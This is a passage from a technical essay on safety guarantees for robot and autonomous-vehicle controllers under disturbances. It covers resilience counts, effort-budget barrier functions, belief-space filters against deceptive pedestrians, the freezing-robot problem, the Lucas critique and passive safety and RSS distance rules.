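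If a system is stable without control, its guarantee can weaken gradually. With a growth factor of 0.8, the worst-case guarantee disappeared at W = 0.81, but the slightly larger interval ±1.05 is invariant with the same control limit. The state can therefore exceed the safe limit by at most 0.05, which may be acceptable if the engineer has left that much margin. For an unstable system, input-to-state safety replaces the bound on the disturbance with the assumption that the controller can always apply a larger input.

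The definition uses the largest disturbance in the whole run, so a single shock permanently enlarges the guaranteed region. The inequality for dh/dt is more informative because it depends only on the disturbance at each moment. After a shock passes, h rises again at a rate that depends on λ.

### Counting the violations

If large disturbances are rare, an engineer can ask how many of them the system can withstand. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada introduced this approach for safety requirements as "games with unmodeled intermittent disturbances". They model the system as a finite graph of states. Ordinary edges show what the controller and its surroundings can do in one step, and *disturbance edges* show where the system may end up if a control action goes wrong. The engineer does not have to specify how often or with what probability this happens.

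*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) gives each state a *resilience* value. A value of k means the controller can succeed despite k − 1 disturbances, whenever they occur, but not despite k.

Consider a delivery robot that repeatedly crosses a hall through either a wide or a narrow passage. Its floor is sometimes slippery.

| State | Ordinary moves | After a slip | Resilience | Slips tolerated |
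|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | middle of wide passage, or narrow passage | cannot slip | 2 | 1 |
| Middle of wide passage | junction | edge of wide passage | 2 | 1 |
| Edge of wide passage | middle of wide passage | wall | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow passage | junction | wall | 1 | 0 |
| Wall | none (failure) | – | 0 | – |

The calculation works backwards from the wall, which has value 0:

1. One slip takes the robot from the edge or from the narrow passage to the wall, so both get value 1.
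2. No other state forces the robot into a state with value 1, because at the junction it can choose the wide passage.
3. One slip takes the robot from the middle of the wide passage to its edge, so the middle gets value 2.
4. At the junction, the robot must choose between a state with value 2 and one with value 1. It takes the better option, so the junction also gets value 2.

Without slips, both passages are equally safe, so an ordinary synthesis procedure may choose either. A procedure that uses the resilience values chooses the wide one.

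In general, the algorithm alternates between two updates until nothing changes. The first finds states from which a single disturbance leads to a state whose resilience is already known. The second finds states from which the controller cannot meet its requirement without risking a visit to a state whose resilience is already known. The algorithm solves a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states, so computing resilience takes at most a polynomial factor more computation than solving the game without disturbances.

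The states that the updates never reach can tolerate any finite number of disturbances. The algorithm finds those that tolerate infinitely many by solving one more game, in which the opponent may use a disturbance edge at any time. If the robot could park forever at a dock next to the junction, the junction would tolerate infinitely many disturbances. The robot could then satisfy the safety requirement without making any deliveries. Neider and colleagues extended the method from safety to a much wider class of requirements, which can include repeated deliveries.

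With such requirements, some states tolerate any finite number of disturbances but not infinitely many. Suppose a slip only sends the robot back to the start of its route. Any finite number of slips would only delay its deliveries, but if the slips never stopped, it might never deliver anything. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019) proves that under pure safety requirements, if each state has only finitely many successors, every state tolerates either a fixed number of disturbances or infinitely many. The result covers some infinite graphs, such as those of programs with an unlimited call stack, but computing the resilience of a starting state in those graphs can take triply exponential time.

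In *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design*, Samuel, Mallik and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a simulated wheeled robot with continuous motion. They divided its state space into a grid and modelled ordinary disturbances of at most 0.05 in each direction, along with occasional larger spikes. The controller from an ordinary synthesis tool sent the robot through a narrow passage because the route was shorter, while the resilient controller sent it through a wider one. With spikes of up to 0.5, the method found 16 levels of resilience, but with spikes of up to 2 it found only 3, since fewer spikes were enough to push the robot into an obstacle. Computing the ordinary controller took 24 minutes, while computing the resilient one took 49 minutes with the larger spikes and more than 7 hours with the smaller ones.

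The same calculation for the one-variable example shows how strongly the count depends on spike size. Let ordinary disturbances be at most 0.45 and spikes at most 0.6.

- A state within ±0.75 is safe if no spike occurs.
- A state within ±0.625 tolerates one spike, because a spike takes it no further than 1.2 × 0.625 = 0.75.
- A state within ±0.52 tolerates two, because the first spike leaves it within ±0.625.
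- No state tolerates three. Even from x = 0, three spikes in a row take the state to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, from which ordinary disturbances can push it out of the safe set.

If spikes can reach 0.76, no state can withstand one, because even from x = 0 a spike of that size takes the state beyond 0.75. Counting the large disturbances means limiting their number instead of bounding every disturbance, but the engineer still has to specify where a large one can take the system. Neider and colleagues take the disturbance edges as given, and Samuel and colleagues note that good models of disturbances are not always easy to obtain.

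The count also leaves out recovery. After a spike takes the state from zero to 0.6, the controller can bring it back to 0.57, 0.534 and 0.491, even if the ordinary disturbances always push outwards at full strength. The state is then within ±0.52 again and can tolerate two more spikes. The system can therefore survive a spike at every fourth step forever, although its count is only two. If a spike occurs at every third step, the state has too little time to recover, and the fifth spike pushes it out of the safe set. Similarly, the delivery robot survives any number of slips if it always gets back to the middle before the next one. The effect of two spikes depends on the time between them, but the count is based on the worst timing, so it gives no guarantee once spikes are frequent, even if they are far enough apart to be harmless.

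### Limiting the total disturbance

Counting spikes gives one of 0.46 the same weight as one of 0.6. Limiting the total disturbance avoids this problem and requires no limit on the size of any single shock. Earlier work on reachability used limits on total energy, and *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) turns the idea into a safety filter. LEAP stands for "least-effort adversarial potential", which is the smallest total disturbance that can make the system fail while a given fallback is in control.

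Let ℓ(d) be the effort of a disturbance d. It can be any measure that is never negative and is zero when there is no disturbance, such as the size |d| or the square d². The certificate is

J(x) = the least total of ℓ(d), over all disturbances that cause a failure from x under the fallback

J is zero in a failed state and infinite if no disturbance can cause a failure. J differs from the safety margins of worst-case games, which usually measure distance. A robot near a box but heading away from it has a small distance margin. Its J may still be large, because a disturbance would have to turn it around to cause a collision.

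In the one-variable example, let ℓ be the size of w and let the fallback steer as close to zero as it can. The cheapest way to cause a failure is a single shock, because the fallback partly undoes any smaller push before the next one arrives. This gives

- J(x) = 1 when |x| ≤ 0.5;
- J(x) = 1.6 − 1.2|x| when |x| is between 0.5 and 1.

So J is 0.7 at x = 0.75 and 0.4 at the edge of the safe set. These values depend on the fallback. With the gentler rule u = −0.6x, J at x = 0.5 would be 0.7 instead of 1.

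Suppose the total effort of all disturbances, however long the run lasts, stays below a budget D. By the definition of J, the fallback keeps the system safe from every state with J(x) ≥ D. A fallback that is always in control does no useful work, however, so So and colleagues let a task controller act while J > D and switch to the fallback when J ≤ D. They prove that this is also safe from every starting state with J ≥ D, provided that J is finite and continuous:

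1. Suppose the system fails although the total effort is below D. J is then zero at the moment of failure.
2. J changes continuously along the path, so there is a last moment before the failure at which J = D.
3. From that moment on, the fallback is in control, so causing a failure takes an effort of at least D.
4. The whole run contained less effort than that, which is a contradiction.

The states with J ≥ D do not form an invariant set. For example, with D = 0.9, a shock of 0.8 takes the state from 0 to 0.8, where J is only 0.64. The system is still safe because less than 0.1 of the budget remains. Another filter tracks the effort used so far, A, and chooses controls that keep J(x) ≥ D − A. The pairs (x, A) that satisfy this inequality form an invariant set for as long as the budget lasts. The budget guarantee is therefore an invariance proof for a system whose state includes A. This filter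 requires the controller to measure disturbances while it runs.

Step 2 of the switching proof relies on continuous motion, so it can fail for a controller that acts at discrete times. In the one-variable example, D = 0.9 and J(0) = 1, so the switching rule lets the task controller choose any u at x = 0. If it chooses u = 0.6, a disturbance of 0.41 takes the state to 1.01, and the system fails with less than half of the total effort budget used. The state has jumped past the point where the fallback should have taken over. A discrete version needs to check the possible next states before it accepts a control, as the one-step test for invariance does.

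For more complicated systems, So and colleagues approximate J with neural networks. An adversary learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible, and the fallback learns to increase the effort required. Two classifiers identify the states where the fallback fails without any disturbance and those where the adversary cannot cause a failure. As So and colleagues state, the theorems' guarantees for the exact J do not automatically extend to the learned version.

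The experiments compared the learned filter with filters based on hand-designed barriers, on worst-case games with a bounded disturbance, and on the same kind of value computed without disturbance. Each evaluation used 200 runs per configuration.

- A simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, with steering noise that persisted for about half a second at a time. Among configurations that were safe in at least 95% of runs, those using LEAP reached the goal fastest as the noise increased.
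- A simulated robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to cross 12 metres through a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 metres per second. An adversary could briefly push nearby agents towards it. LEAP gave a better trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing than every worst-case filter. Those designed for small disturbances gave too little protection, and those designed for large ones often prevented progress.
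- Six simulated vehicles had to swap places while their motors responded with a delay that had not occurred in training. LEAP had the best trade-off as the delay grew. The worst-case filter was competitive at moderate delays but much worse at long ones.

In a hardware test, a four-legged robot had to visit four waypoints within 30 seconds while a small drone flew nearby. The training model had the drone flying straight at constant speed, but in the test the drone made random turns towards the robot. LEAP had the highest safety rate and brought the robot closest to the final waypoint, and the worst-case filter came second.

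These results support J as a measure of danger, but they are weaker evidence for the budget guarantee. Steering noise and motor delay continue for the whole run, so their total effort exceeds any fixed budget if the run is long enough. LEAP must have done well there for reasons the theorem does not cover, perhaps because a high J also leaves time to recover. The brief pushes in the crowd fit the theory better, since a worst-case filter has to assume the agents push at full strength all the time.

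Even a small persistent disturbance eventually exhausts a budget. In the one-variable example, a constant disturbance of 0.01 uses up a budget of 1 in 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten steps per second, even though the same controller can withstand a constant disturbance of 0.5 forever. Measuring effort by the square of w helps, because small disturbances then use much less of the budget. J(0) is still 1, but the disturbance of 0.01 now takes 10,000 steps to exhaust it.

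The engineer can also define effort to count only the part of a disturbance above some ordinary level. If the first 0.3 is not counted, J(0) falls to 0.7, and a constant disturbance of 0.3 uses none of the budget. But a constant disturbance of 0.31 exhausts the budget in 70 steps, so the engineer again has to trust a bound on ordinary disturbances. A budget sets no separate limit on single shocks, but it assumes that disturbances almost cease in the long run.

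### The same disturbances under each guarantee

The following table compares guarantees based on a fixed bound, a count and a budget under four patterns of disturbance in the one-variable example. The state starts at zero, the disturbances push outwards, and the controller steers as close to zero as it can. The count allows two spikes of up to 0.6 and limits all other disturbances to 0.45. The budget limits the total size of all disturbances to less than 1. The middle columns show how many steps each guarantee covers before the pattern violates its assumption.

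| Disturbance | Fixed bound of 0.5 | Two spikes | Total below 1 | Exit from the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every step | unlimited | unlimited | 99 | never |
| 0.9 once, then none | 0 | 0 | unlimited | never |
| 0.6 at every fourth step, starting with the first, and 0.45 otherwise | 0 | 8 | 1 | never |
| 0.51 at every step | 0 | 2 | 1 | at step 14 |

The budget covers a shock almost twice the fixed bound but loses its guarantee under a disturbance one-fiftieth of that bound. The count covers more of the third pattern than the other two do, but it also gives no guarantee after eight steps, even though the system stays safe forever.

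An engineer who knows that spikes are at least four steps apart can prove this. The proof adds one variable to the state, the number of steps since the last spike, and allows a new spike only when that number is large enough. An ordinary invariance proof then covers the third pattern for all time. The same construction works for counts and budgets, with the number of spikes or the remaining effort as the extra variable. All of these methods replace a limit on each disturbance with a limit on the sequence of disturbances, and someone still has to justify that limit.

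Random noise eventually breaks such limits too. If w is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, the total size of the disturbances reaches 1 after about 7 steps on average. A disturbance above 0.45 occurs about once in 41 steps, so the third arrives after about 120 steps on average. For the same noise, the supermartingale argument gives a probability of at least 99.87% that the state stays safe for 100 steps. An engineer who knows the distribution is therefore better off using it. Counts and budgets are more useful for shocks whose probability nobody can estimate, if there is good reason to believe the shocks are few or brief.

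## What changes when the disturbance is a person who adapts?

A person who discovers that pushing a machine works can do it again, so the interference may not stop after a few brief shocks. A designer can base the disturbance set on what people are physically able to do or on what they are likely to do. A set based on physical ability is likely to stay valid longer, because experience with a machine can quickly change people's habits but hardly changes how fast they can run.

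### Covering every possible action

The worst-case game requires no theory of human behaviour. If W contains every movement a nearby person could physically make, and the controller can keep the state safe for every w in W, the guarantee holds whether that person is careless, helpful or trying to cause a crash. It holds even if they have studied how the controller reacts.

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, treat human-robot interaction as such a game. In their main example, a drone flying near a worker commits to a plan first, and the method scores each plan by the worst response the worker could make. The theory needs a bounded set of human actions, and they note that human biomechanics provides one in practice.

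Even a physical bound requires some knowledge of the person, since someone on a Segway can move much faster than someone on foot. The bound can also be too large for any controller to handle. A robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second cannot escape someone who walks at 1.4 metres per second and wants to bump into it, so if the safe set excludes all contact, no robust control-invariant set exists on an open floor.

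### The freezing robot

Covering every action a person might take makes a planner over-cautious. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second can be anywhere within 2.8 metres of their starting point after two seconds. In a crowd with one person per two square metres, about a dozen people could therefore reach any given spot in that time. A planner that avoids every place where somebody might be will find no free path.

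*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the "freezing robot problem". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs of 6 metres each through unscripted crowds. One planner drove the robot straight ahead and adjusted only its speed. About ten times per second, it predicted where people would be half a second later, which was the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the highest speed that avoided them. This planner was always safe by design, but when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped and waited for people to leave. A strict worst-case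 planner would presumably have stopped in thinner crowds, since this one guarded only against the movements it predicted. Human operators steered the same robot through denser crowds without an emergency stop.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports the argument that a robot could freeze even if it knew everybody's exact future path. If the planner treats those paths as fixed, a dense crowd may leave the robot no gap to move through. But people make room for one another, and may do the same for a robot that moves forward. Trautman and colleagues therefore built a planner that predicts the movements of the robot and the crowd together, and gives a low probability to any combination in which two of them come too close.

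| What the planner predicts | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's likely destination | 126 | 63% |
| Mutual avoidance | 89 | 28% |
| Both | 108 | 19% |

If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe. The operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced the crowd. All of these planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

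The cooperative planner does better because it relies on people to step aside, but they do not have to. In one run, a cafeteria patron noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a free path, and kept moving to stay in front of it.

### Predicting what people will do

Designers usually reduce over-caution by shrinking the disturbance set. In Christie and Losey's method, the designer can choose how wide a range of human actions the robot considers. A narrower range makes the robot rely more on its prediction of the person and less on the limits of the human body.

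A robot that assumes a pedestrian cannot exceed a certain speed relies on a physical limit, which an engineer can check by measurement and which holds whatever the pedestrian thinks of the robot. If the robot instead assumes that the pedestrian will not turn back, it relies on the pedestrian's intentions. The pedestrian can turn back at any moment, and may have a reason to do so after learning that the robot relies on this assumption.

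A robot can reduce this risk by revising its prediction as it observes the person. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller whose safety analysis includes these revisions. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) calls the resulting method a belief-space safety filter and shows how to certify one. The *belief* is the set of probabilities the robot currently assigns to its hypotheses about the person.

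The main example is a self-driving car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine destinations. The filter works as follows:

1. List the possible types of person and give each type a set of possible actions. In the example, a pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only.
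2. Assign a probability to each type. After each observed movement, multiply the probability of each type by how likely that movement is for that type, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. Set aside every type whose probability is below a threshold, which is 0.2 for the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider. The *inferred bound*, Ŵ, contains all the actions open to the remaining types. A type that was set aside returns if its probability recovers.
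4. Add the belief b to the physical state x, giving a larger state z = (x, b). The car contributes 5 variables, the person 2 and the belief 11, so z has 18.
5. Solve the Isaacs equation for this larger state.
6. While the system runs, let the task controller act as long as the value of the predicted next state stays above a chosen level δ. Otherwise switch to the fallback.

In the notation used earlier for the Isaacs equation, step 5 is

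V(z) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w in Ŵ(z) of V(F(z, u, w)) }

where F gives both the next physical state and the next belief. The opponent may now choose only from Ŵ(z), so the disturbance set shrinks and grows with the evidence. Each w also changes the belief, and with it the actions available to the opponent later. The equation therefore covers an opponent who behaves misleadingly now in order to have better options afterwards. The controller can also act to gain information. In one simulated run, the car turned left, and the person responded with a movement that exposed them as a pedestrian. Since a pedestrian could not move back fast enough to cause a collision, the car turned right and passed in front.

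Hu and colleagues prove that the car stays safe from every state with V(z) ≥ 0 if V is exact and the person's actions always lie within the current inferred bound. They call the second condition the *inference hypothesis*. With a threshold of zero, no type is ever set aside, so the filter again guards against every listed type.

An example with invented numbers shows how the hypothesis can fail. Suppose the update in step 2 models a person's crossing speed as normally distributed around the average for their type, with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second. The average is 0 for pedestrians and 4 for Segway riders, and each type starts with a probability of 50%. If a Segway rider moves at 1 metre per second for two steps, the probability assigned to a Segway falls to 12%, because that speed is closer to the pedestrian average. The filter then allows for at most 2 metres per second, but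 the rider can accelerate to 8.

A person who moves at exactly 2 metres per second gives the car no information, because that speed is equally far from both averages. The probabilities stay at 50%, and the filter keeps guarding against both types. The car loses time and space, but this kind of deception is consistent with the inference hypothesis, so the proof still applies.

### Tests against a deceptive opponent

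An exact solution is impractical with 18 variables, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks for both the car and the person. The simulated opponent learned to alternate between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider, which kept the car's belief about which one it faced close to even. The table compares the belief-space controller with one that always guards against every type, in 1,000 trials for each kind of person. A trial counted as unfinished if it ended in failure or took more than 10 seconds.

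| Simulated person | Belief-space: failed | Belief-space: unfinished | All types: failed | All types: unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the inferred bound | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Deceptive, free to leave the bound | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Heading for a destination, with some randomness | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

The belief-space controller failed about six times as often when the deceptive opponent could act outside the inferred bound. The other controller was much safer against that opponent, but it rarely got the car past in time.

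In theory, a controller that guards against every type should never fail from a state it can defend, so its failures here probably came from the neural networks. Hu and colleagues also tested a simplified version with five variables, for which they could solve the equation accurately on a grid. In that version, this cautious controller had no failures in 1,000 trials, whether or not the person respected the inference hypothesis. The belief-space controller also had no failures when the hypothesis held, but it failed in 3.3% of trials when the hypothesis did not hold. When the hypothesis held, the belief-space controller took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the cautious controller.

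Hu's 2026 paper describes a way to certify how often such a filter keeps the system safe when both the networks and the inference make mistakes. The method draws starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulates 10 seconds from each against the trained opponent, and counts the failures. The system failed in 438 of 20,000 runs. A standard statistical bound then gives 99.999% confidence that the system stays safe from at least 97.34% of starting states drawn the same way.

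Most of the failures happened because the person left the inferred bound. This occurred in 475 of the 20,000 runs, and 338 of those runs failed. When the inference was correct throughout, only about 0.5% of runs failed. Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would hold, and repeated the test on the states the classifier accepted. This reduced the number of failures to 107 and raised the certified level to 99.21%. The inference was wrong in 101 of those 107 runs.

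The classifier rejects about 4.7% of states, and in those the car needs a more conservative filter or a human driver. The alternative is to raise δ, which shrinks the safe set everywhere. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 gave a certified level of 98.7%, still below the level with the classifier. Hu reports that raising δ enough to match that level led to a much higher rejection rate.

These percentages apply to one trained opponent. Hu says they are not worst-case guarantees, but expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent. That expectation is reasonable for ordinary pedestrians, but less convincing for someone who has practised against the finished filter and found a weakness the trained opponent missed. The certificate also assumes that applying the filter does not change the distribution of interactions, and Hu warns that it may no longer hold if the car's actions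 substantially change how people behave.

### Learning that a machine always yields

People can adapt over months as well as within a single encounter. The urban planner Adam Millard-Ball modelled pedestrian crossings as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or inattentive. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that pedestrians could cross in front of automated vehicles with impunity, provided the vehicles have enough distance to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also concludes that this strategic disadvantage would slow automated vehicles in urban traffic and might hamper their adoption.

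The stronger the guarantee that a car will stop, the more incentive a pedestrian has to step in front of it. Suppose stepping out saves a pedestrian 5 seconds of waiting, and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below 5 in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much. But if a car is certain to stop whenever it has enough distance, stepping out at that distance always saves time.

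Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that does not always yield. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approach each other, its controller repeatedly chooses at random between full and half speed. The vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but it is never certain to give way. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians had to take small steps. The pedestrians won 57% of the encounters in which the two would otherwise have collided, and the vehicle won 43%.

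A passenger in the vehicle could stop it at any time by releasing a handle, and did so three times. The people involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safety feature. Three cases are little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but they show that a safeguard can cause some of the behaviour it protects against.

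A vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield may avoid freezing, but refusing conflicts with a worst-case guarantee, because if the person might still step out, driving on is unsafe for some w in the disturbance set. Soni and Fox suggest a milder threat, in which the vehicle comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone. A safe set that excludes only collisions would permit this if the vehicle could still stop in time.

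Evidence from traffic is mixed. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cut-ins by drivers ahead of Waymo automated cars with 3,172 ahead of other human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for human drivers. The difference remained when they compared cases at similar speeds.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may have correctly judged that its reliable braking makes a smaller gap safe. Either way, a disturbance set fitted to how drivers treat one another would be wrong for the automated car. But the most dangerous cut-ins, with gaps under 5 metres, were less common in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the gap was not closing when the other car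 entered the lane. Alhuraish and colleagues also point out that automated cars tend to leave more space ahead, which may itself affect which gaps drivers accept. They compared two kinds of car over the same period, so their data cannot show whether drivers' behaviour changed as they gained experience.

Some people become more careful around automated vehicles. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that slow-moving pedestrians gave way to fast automated vehicles more often than to conventional ones. It suggests that unfamiliarity may be the reason, in which case the extra caution may fade. In a pilot simulator study, TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that most drivers judged gaps the same way whichever kind of vehicle was approaching, but a few felt more confident about pulling out in front of an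 automated one. TRL warned that drivers had very little experience of such vehicles and might adapt later.

Deliberate obstruction has also occurred on public roads. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A taxi stopped this way may still satisfy its collision guarantee, but it no longer carries passengers and may block the road.

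### The Lucas critique

Economists call the general form of this problem the *Lucas critique*. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of a new policy. Such equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy, and people decide differently once the policy changes. For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower in years of high inflation. If a government then raises inflation permanently to create jobs, firms and workers come to expect the higher inflation and adjust prices and wages, so the gain in employment disappears.

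A disturbance set fitted to human behaviour may stop being valid once people adapt to the controller. Suppose an engineer designs a controller for disturbances up to W, and let A(W) be the largest disturbance that people cause once this controller is in use. The guarantee holds after deployment only if A(W) ≤ W. Data collected before deployment cannot confirm this, because people have not yet had a chance to respond to the new controller.

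In the one-variable example, suppose people push harder against a controller that tolerates more, so that A(W) = 0.3 + kW, where k measures how strongly they adapt. Suppose also that the engineer keeps redesigning the controller, starting with a design for 0.3.

- If k = 0.3, people respond with pushes of up to 0.39. After a redesign for 0.39 they push up to 0.417, and then up to 0.425. The figures settle near 0.43, where an invariant interval of about ±0.86 exists.
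- If k = 0.5, people respond with pushes of up to 0.45, for which the engineer can still find an invariant interval. After that redesign they push up to 0.525. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so no controller can guarantee safety.

The staged redesigns described earlier, which add an allowance for how people will respond to each new controller, require a known limit on quantities like k. If nobody can physically push harder than 0.48, the engineer doesn't need that limit and can design for 0.48 from the start. The interval ±0.6 then stays invariant however people adapt.

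Lucas's remedy was to model the preferences and constraints behind people's decisions, in the hope that these stay the same when the policy changes. Soni and Fox's model takes this approach, deriving a pedestrian's behaviour from the value of time and the value of avoiding a collision. In the best fit to their data, avoiding a collision was worth only 3 seconds of the pedestrian's time, whereas they had expected something like millions of seconds for a real collision. The pedestrians knew that the vehicle was slow and that a passenger could stop it, and some may have been avoiding only an uncomfortably close approach. A value fitted under one safety arrangement may therefore be badly wrong under another.

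### How much ordinary cooperation helps

Most people who meet a robot aren't trying to make it fail. The cafeteria crowds made room for the robot, and the planner that relied on this was more than three times as safe as the one that ignored it. Hu and colleagues' controller failed in only 0.5% of trials with a simulated person who was heading for a destination. Repeated encounters can also make people easier to predict, as both sides learn what to expect. Traffic law gives everybody a reason to behave predictably.

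Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, provide some support for this view. They analysed 7,636 real lane changes and looked for social dilemmas, in which drivers are tempted to act selfishly although cooperation would be better overall. They found one in about 4% of cases for the driver changing lanes and in about 11% for the driver behind. The game of chicken was rare. When they simulated repeated encounters using payoffs estimated from these data, cooperation increased over time, whatever the share of automated vehicles. However, they did not follow real drivers over time to see whether the same happens on the road, and they present the study mainly as a method because of inaccuracies in the data.

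Suppose the belief-space controller fails in 0.5% of encounters with ordinary people and in 36.4% of encounters with deceivers who ignore the inferred bound. If one encounter in a thousand involves such a deceiver, the overall failure rate rises only to about 0.54%. Deceivers would have to account for about 1.4% of encounters to cause half of all failures. For an operator who needs a low average failure rate, ordinary carelessness and errors in the networks may therefore matter more than deception.

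The share of deceivers can change after deployment. A trick that works on one car is likely to work on every car with the same software, and people can teach it to one another. If it saves them time at no risk, more of them will use it. Fines and social disapproval discourage this, but they work best when somebody can tell obstruction from ordinary behaviour, and a pedestrian who steps out early may be doing nothing illegal.

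Cooperation and law therefore help establish a probability of safety, which the operator has to keep measuring, but they add nothing to a guarantee that must hold for every person. Hu suggests combining the two approaches by switching, whenever the inference looks unreliable, to a conservative filter that does not use the belief. A deceiver could still exploit this to slow or stop the car, but would find it harder to cause a collision.

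## Which promises need no bound on what others do?

No controller can guarantee that a slow robot never touches a faster person who wants to bump into it. A designer could prove this guarantee by assuming that nobody walks into robots on purpose, but a single person who did so would make the assumption false. The designer can instead leave the disturbance set unchanged and enlarge the safe set to permit contact while the robot is standing still. The robot can then satisfy the specification by stopping in time, whatever the person intends.

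### Stopping before contact

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a series of such guarantees for wheeled robots and checked the proofs with a theorem prover. Their robot drives forward along curves, accelerates at up to A, brakes at a rate of at least b, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds.

*Static safety* means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. A robot moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If it has just decided to accelerate, it may speed up for another ε seconds before it can brake. It may therefore accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

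v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

*Passive safety* means that the robot can be in a collision only while it is at rest. Obstacles may now move at any speed up to V and change direction instantly. The robot needs up to ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds to stop, so the required distance grows by V times that duration.

Passive safety allows a robot to stop directly in front of a cyclist who has no time to react. Mitsch and colleagues describe this as letting the robot "go kamikaze". *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If they react within τ seconds and can brake at a rate of at least b′, this requirement adds τV + V²/(2b′) to the required distance.

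The following table gives the distances for a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with A and b both 1 metre per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds. People are assumed to move at up to 1.4 metres per second, react within half a second and slow down by at least 2 metres per second squared.

| Guarantee | Assumption about others | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 0.71 m |
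| Passive safety | They never exceed speed V | 2.39 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They never exceed V, react within τ and can brake at b′ or more | 3.58 m |

The proof of passive safety uses the invariant that, while the robot is moving, its distance from every obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b. When the robot brakes at rate b, this required distance shrinks at v + V metres per second. The actual distance cannot shrink faster than that, even if the obstacle heads straight for the robot, so braking preserves the invariant.

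The friendly guarantee also requires proof that the obstacle can stop without a collision once the robot has stopped, which Mitsch and colleagues provide. If the obstacle instead keeps going and hits the robot, they consider the obstacle to blame and the robot safe.

Like other guarantees based on physical ability, passive safety assumes nothing about intentions, but it needs V, the limit on obstacle speed. The required distance grows with V, so without a limit only a robot that stays at rest is passively safe. Because standing still satisfies all three guarantees, Mitsch and colleagues separately proved conditions under which the robot can also reach a destination or get through an intersection.

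These conditions may not hold in a crowd. With the same acceleration, braking and reaction time, a robot moving at only 0.3 metres per second needs 0.82 metres of clear space to accelerate. In a crowd with one person per two square metres, an average of about one person is within that distance, so the robot would often freeze, even if nobody meant to stop it.

A robot that cannot see behind itself needs a still weaker guarantee, because it cannot ensure that nothing will run into its back while it is driving. Mitsch and colleagues define *passive orientation safety*, which does not count such collisions as violations if the robot could have stopped within the area it could observe. The guarantee therefore depends on who was responsible for a collision as well as on whether one occurred.

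### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car on a motorway cannot rely on stopping to stay safe, because the car behind may hit it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car surrounded by other vehicles. According to the paper, the car cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. The paper's goal is therefore a car that never causes an accident, though it may still be in one.

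Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into rules for driving. The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. If two cars are travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

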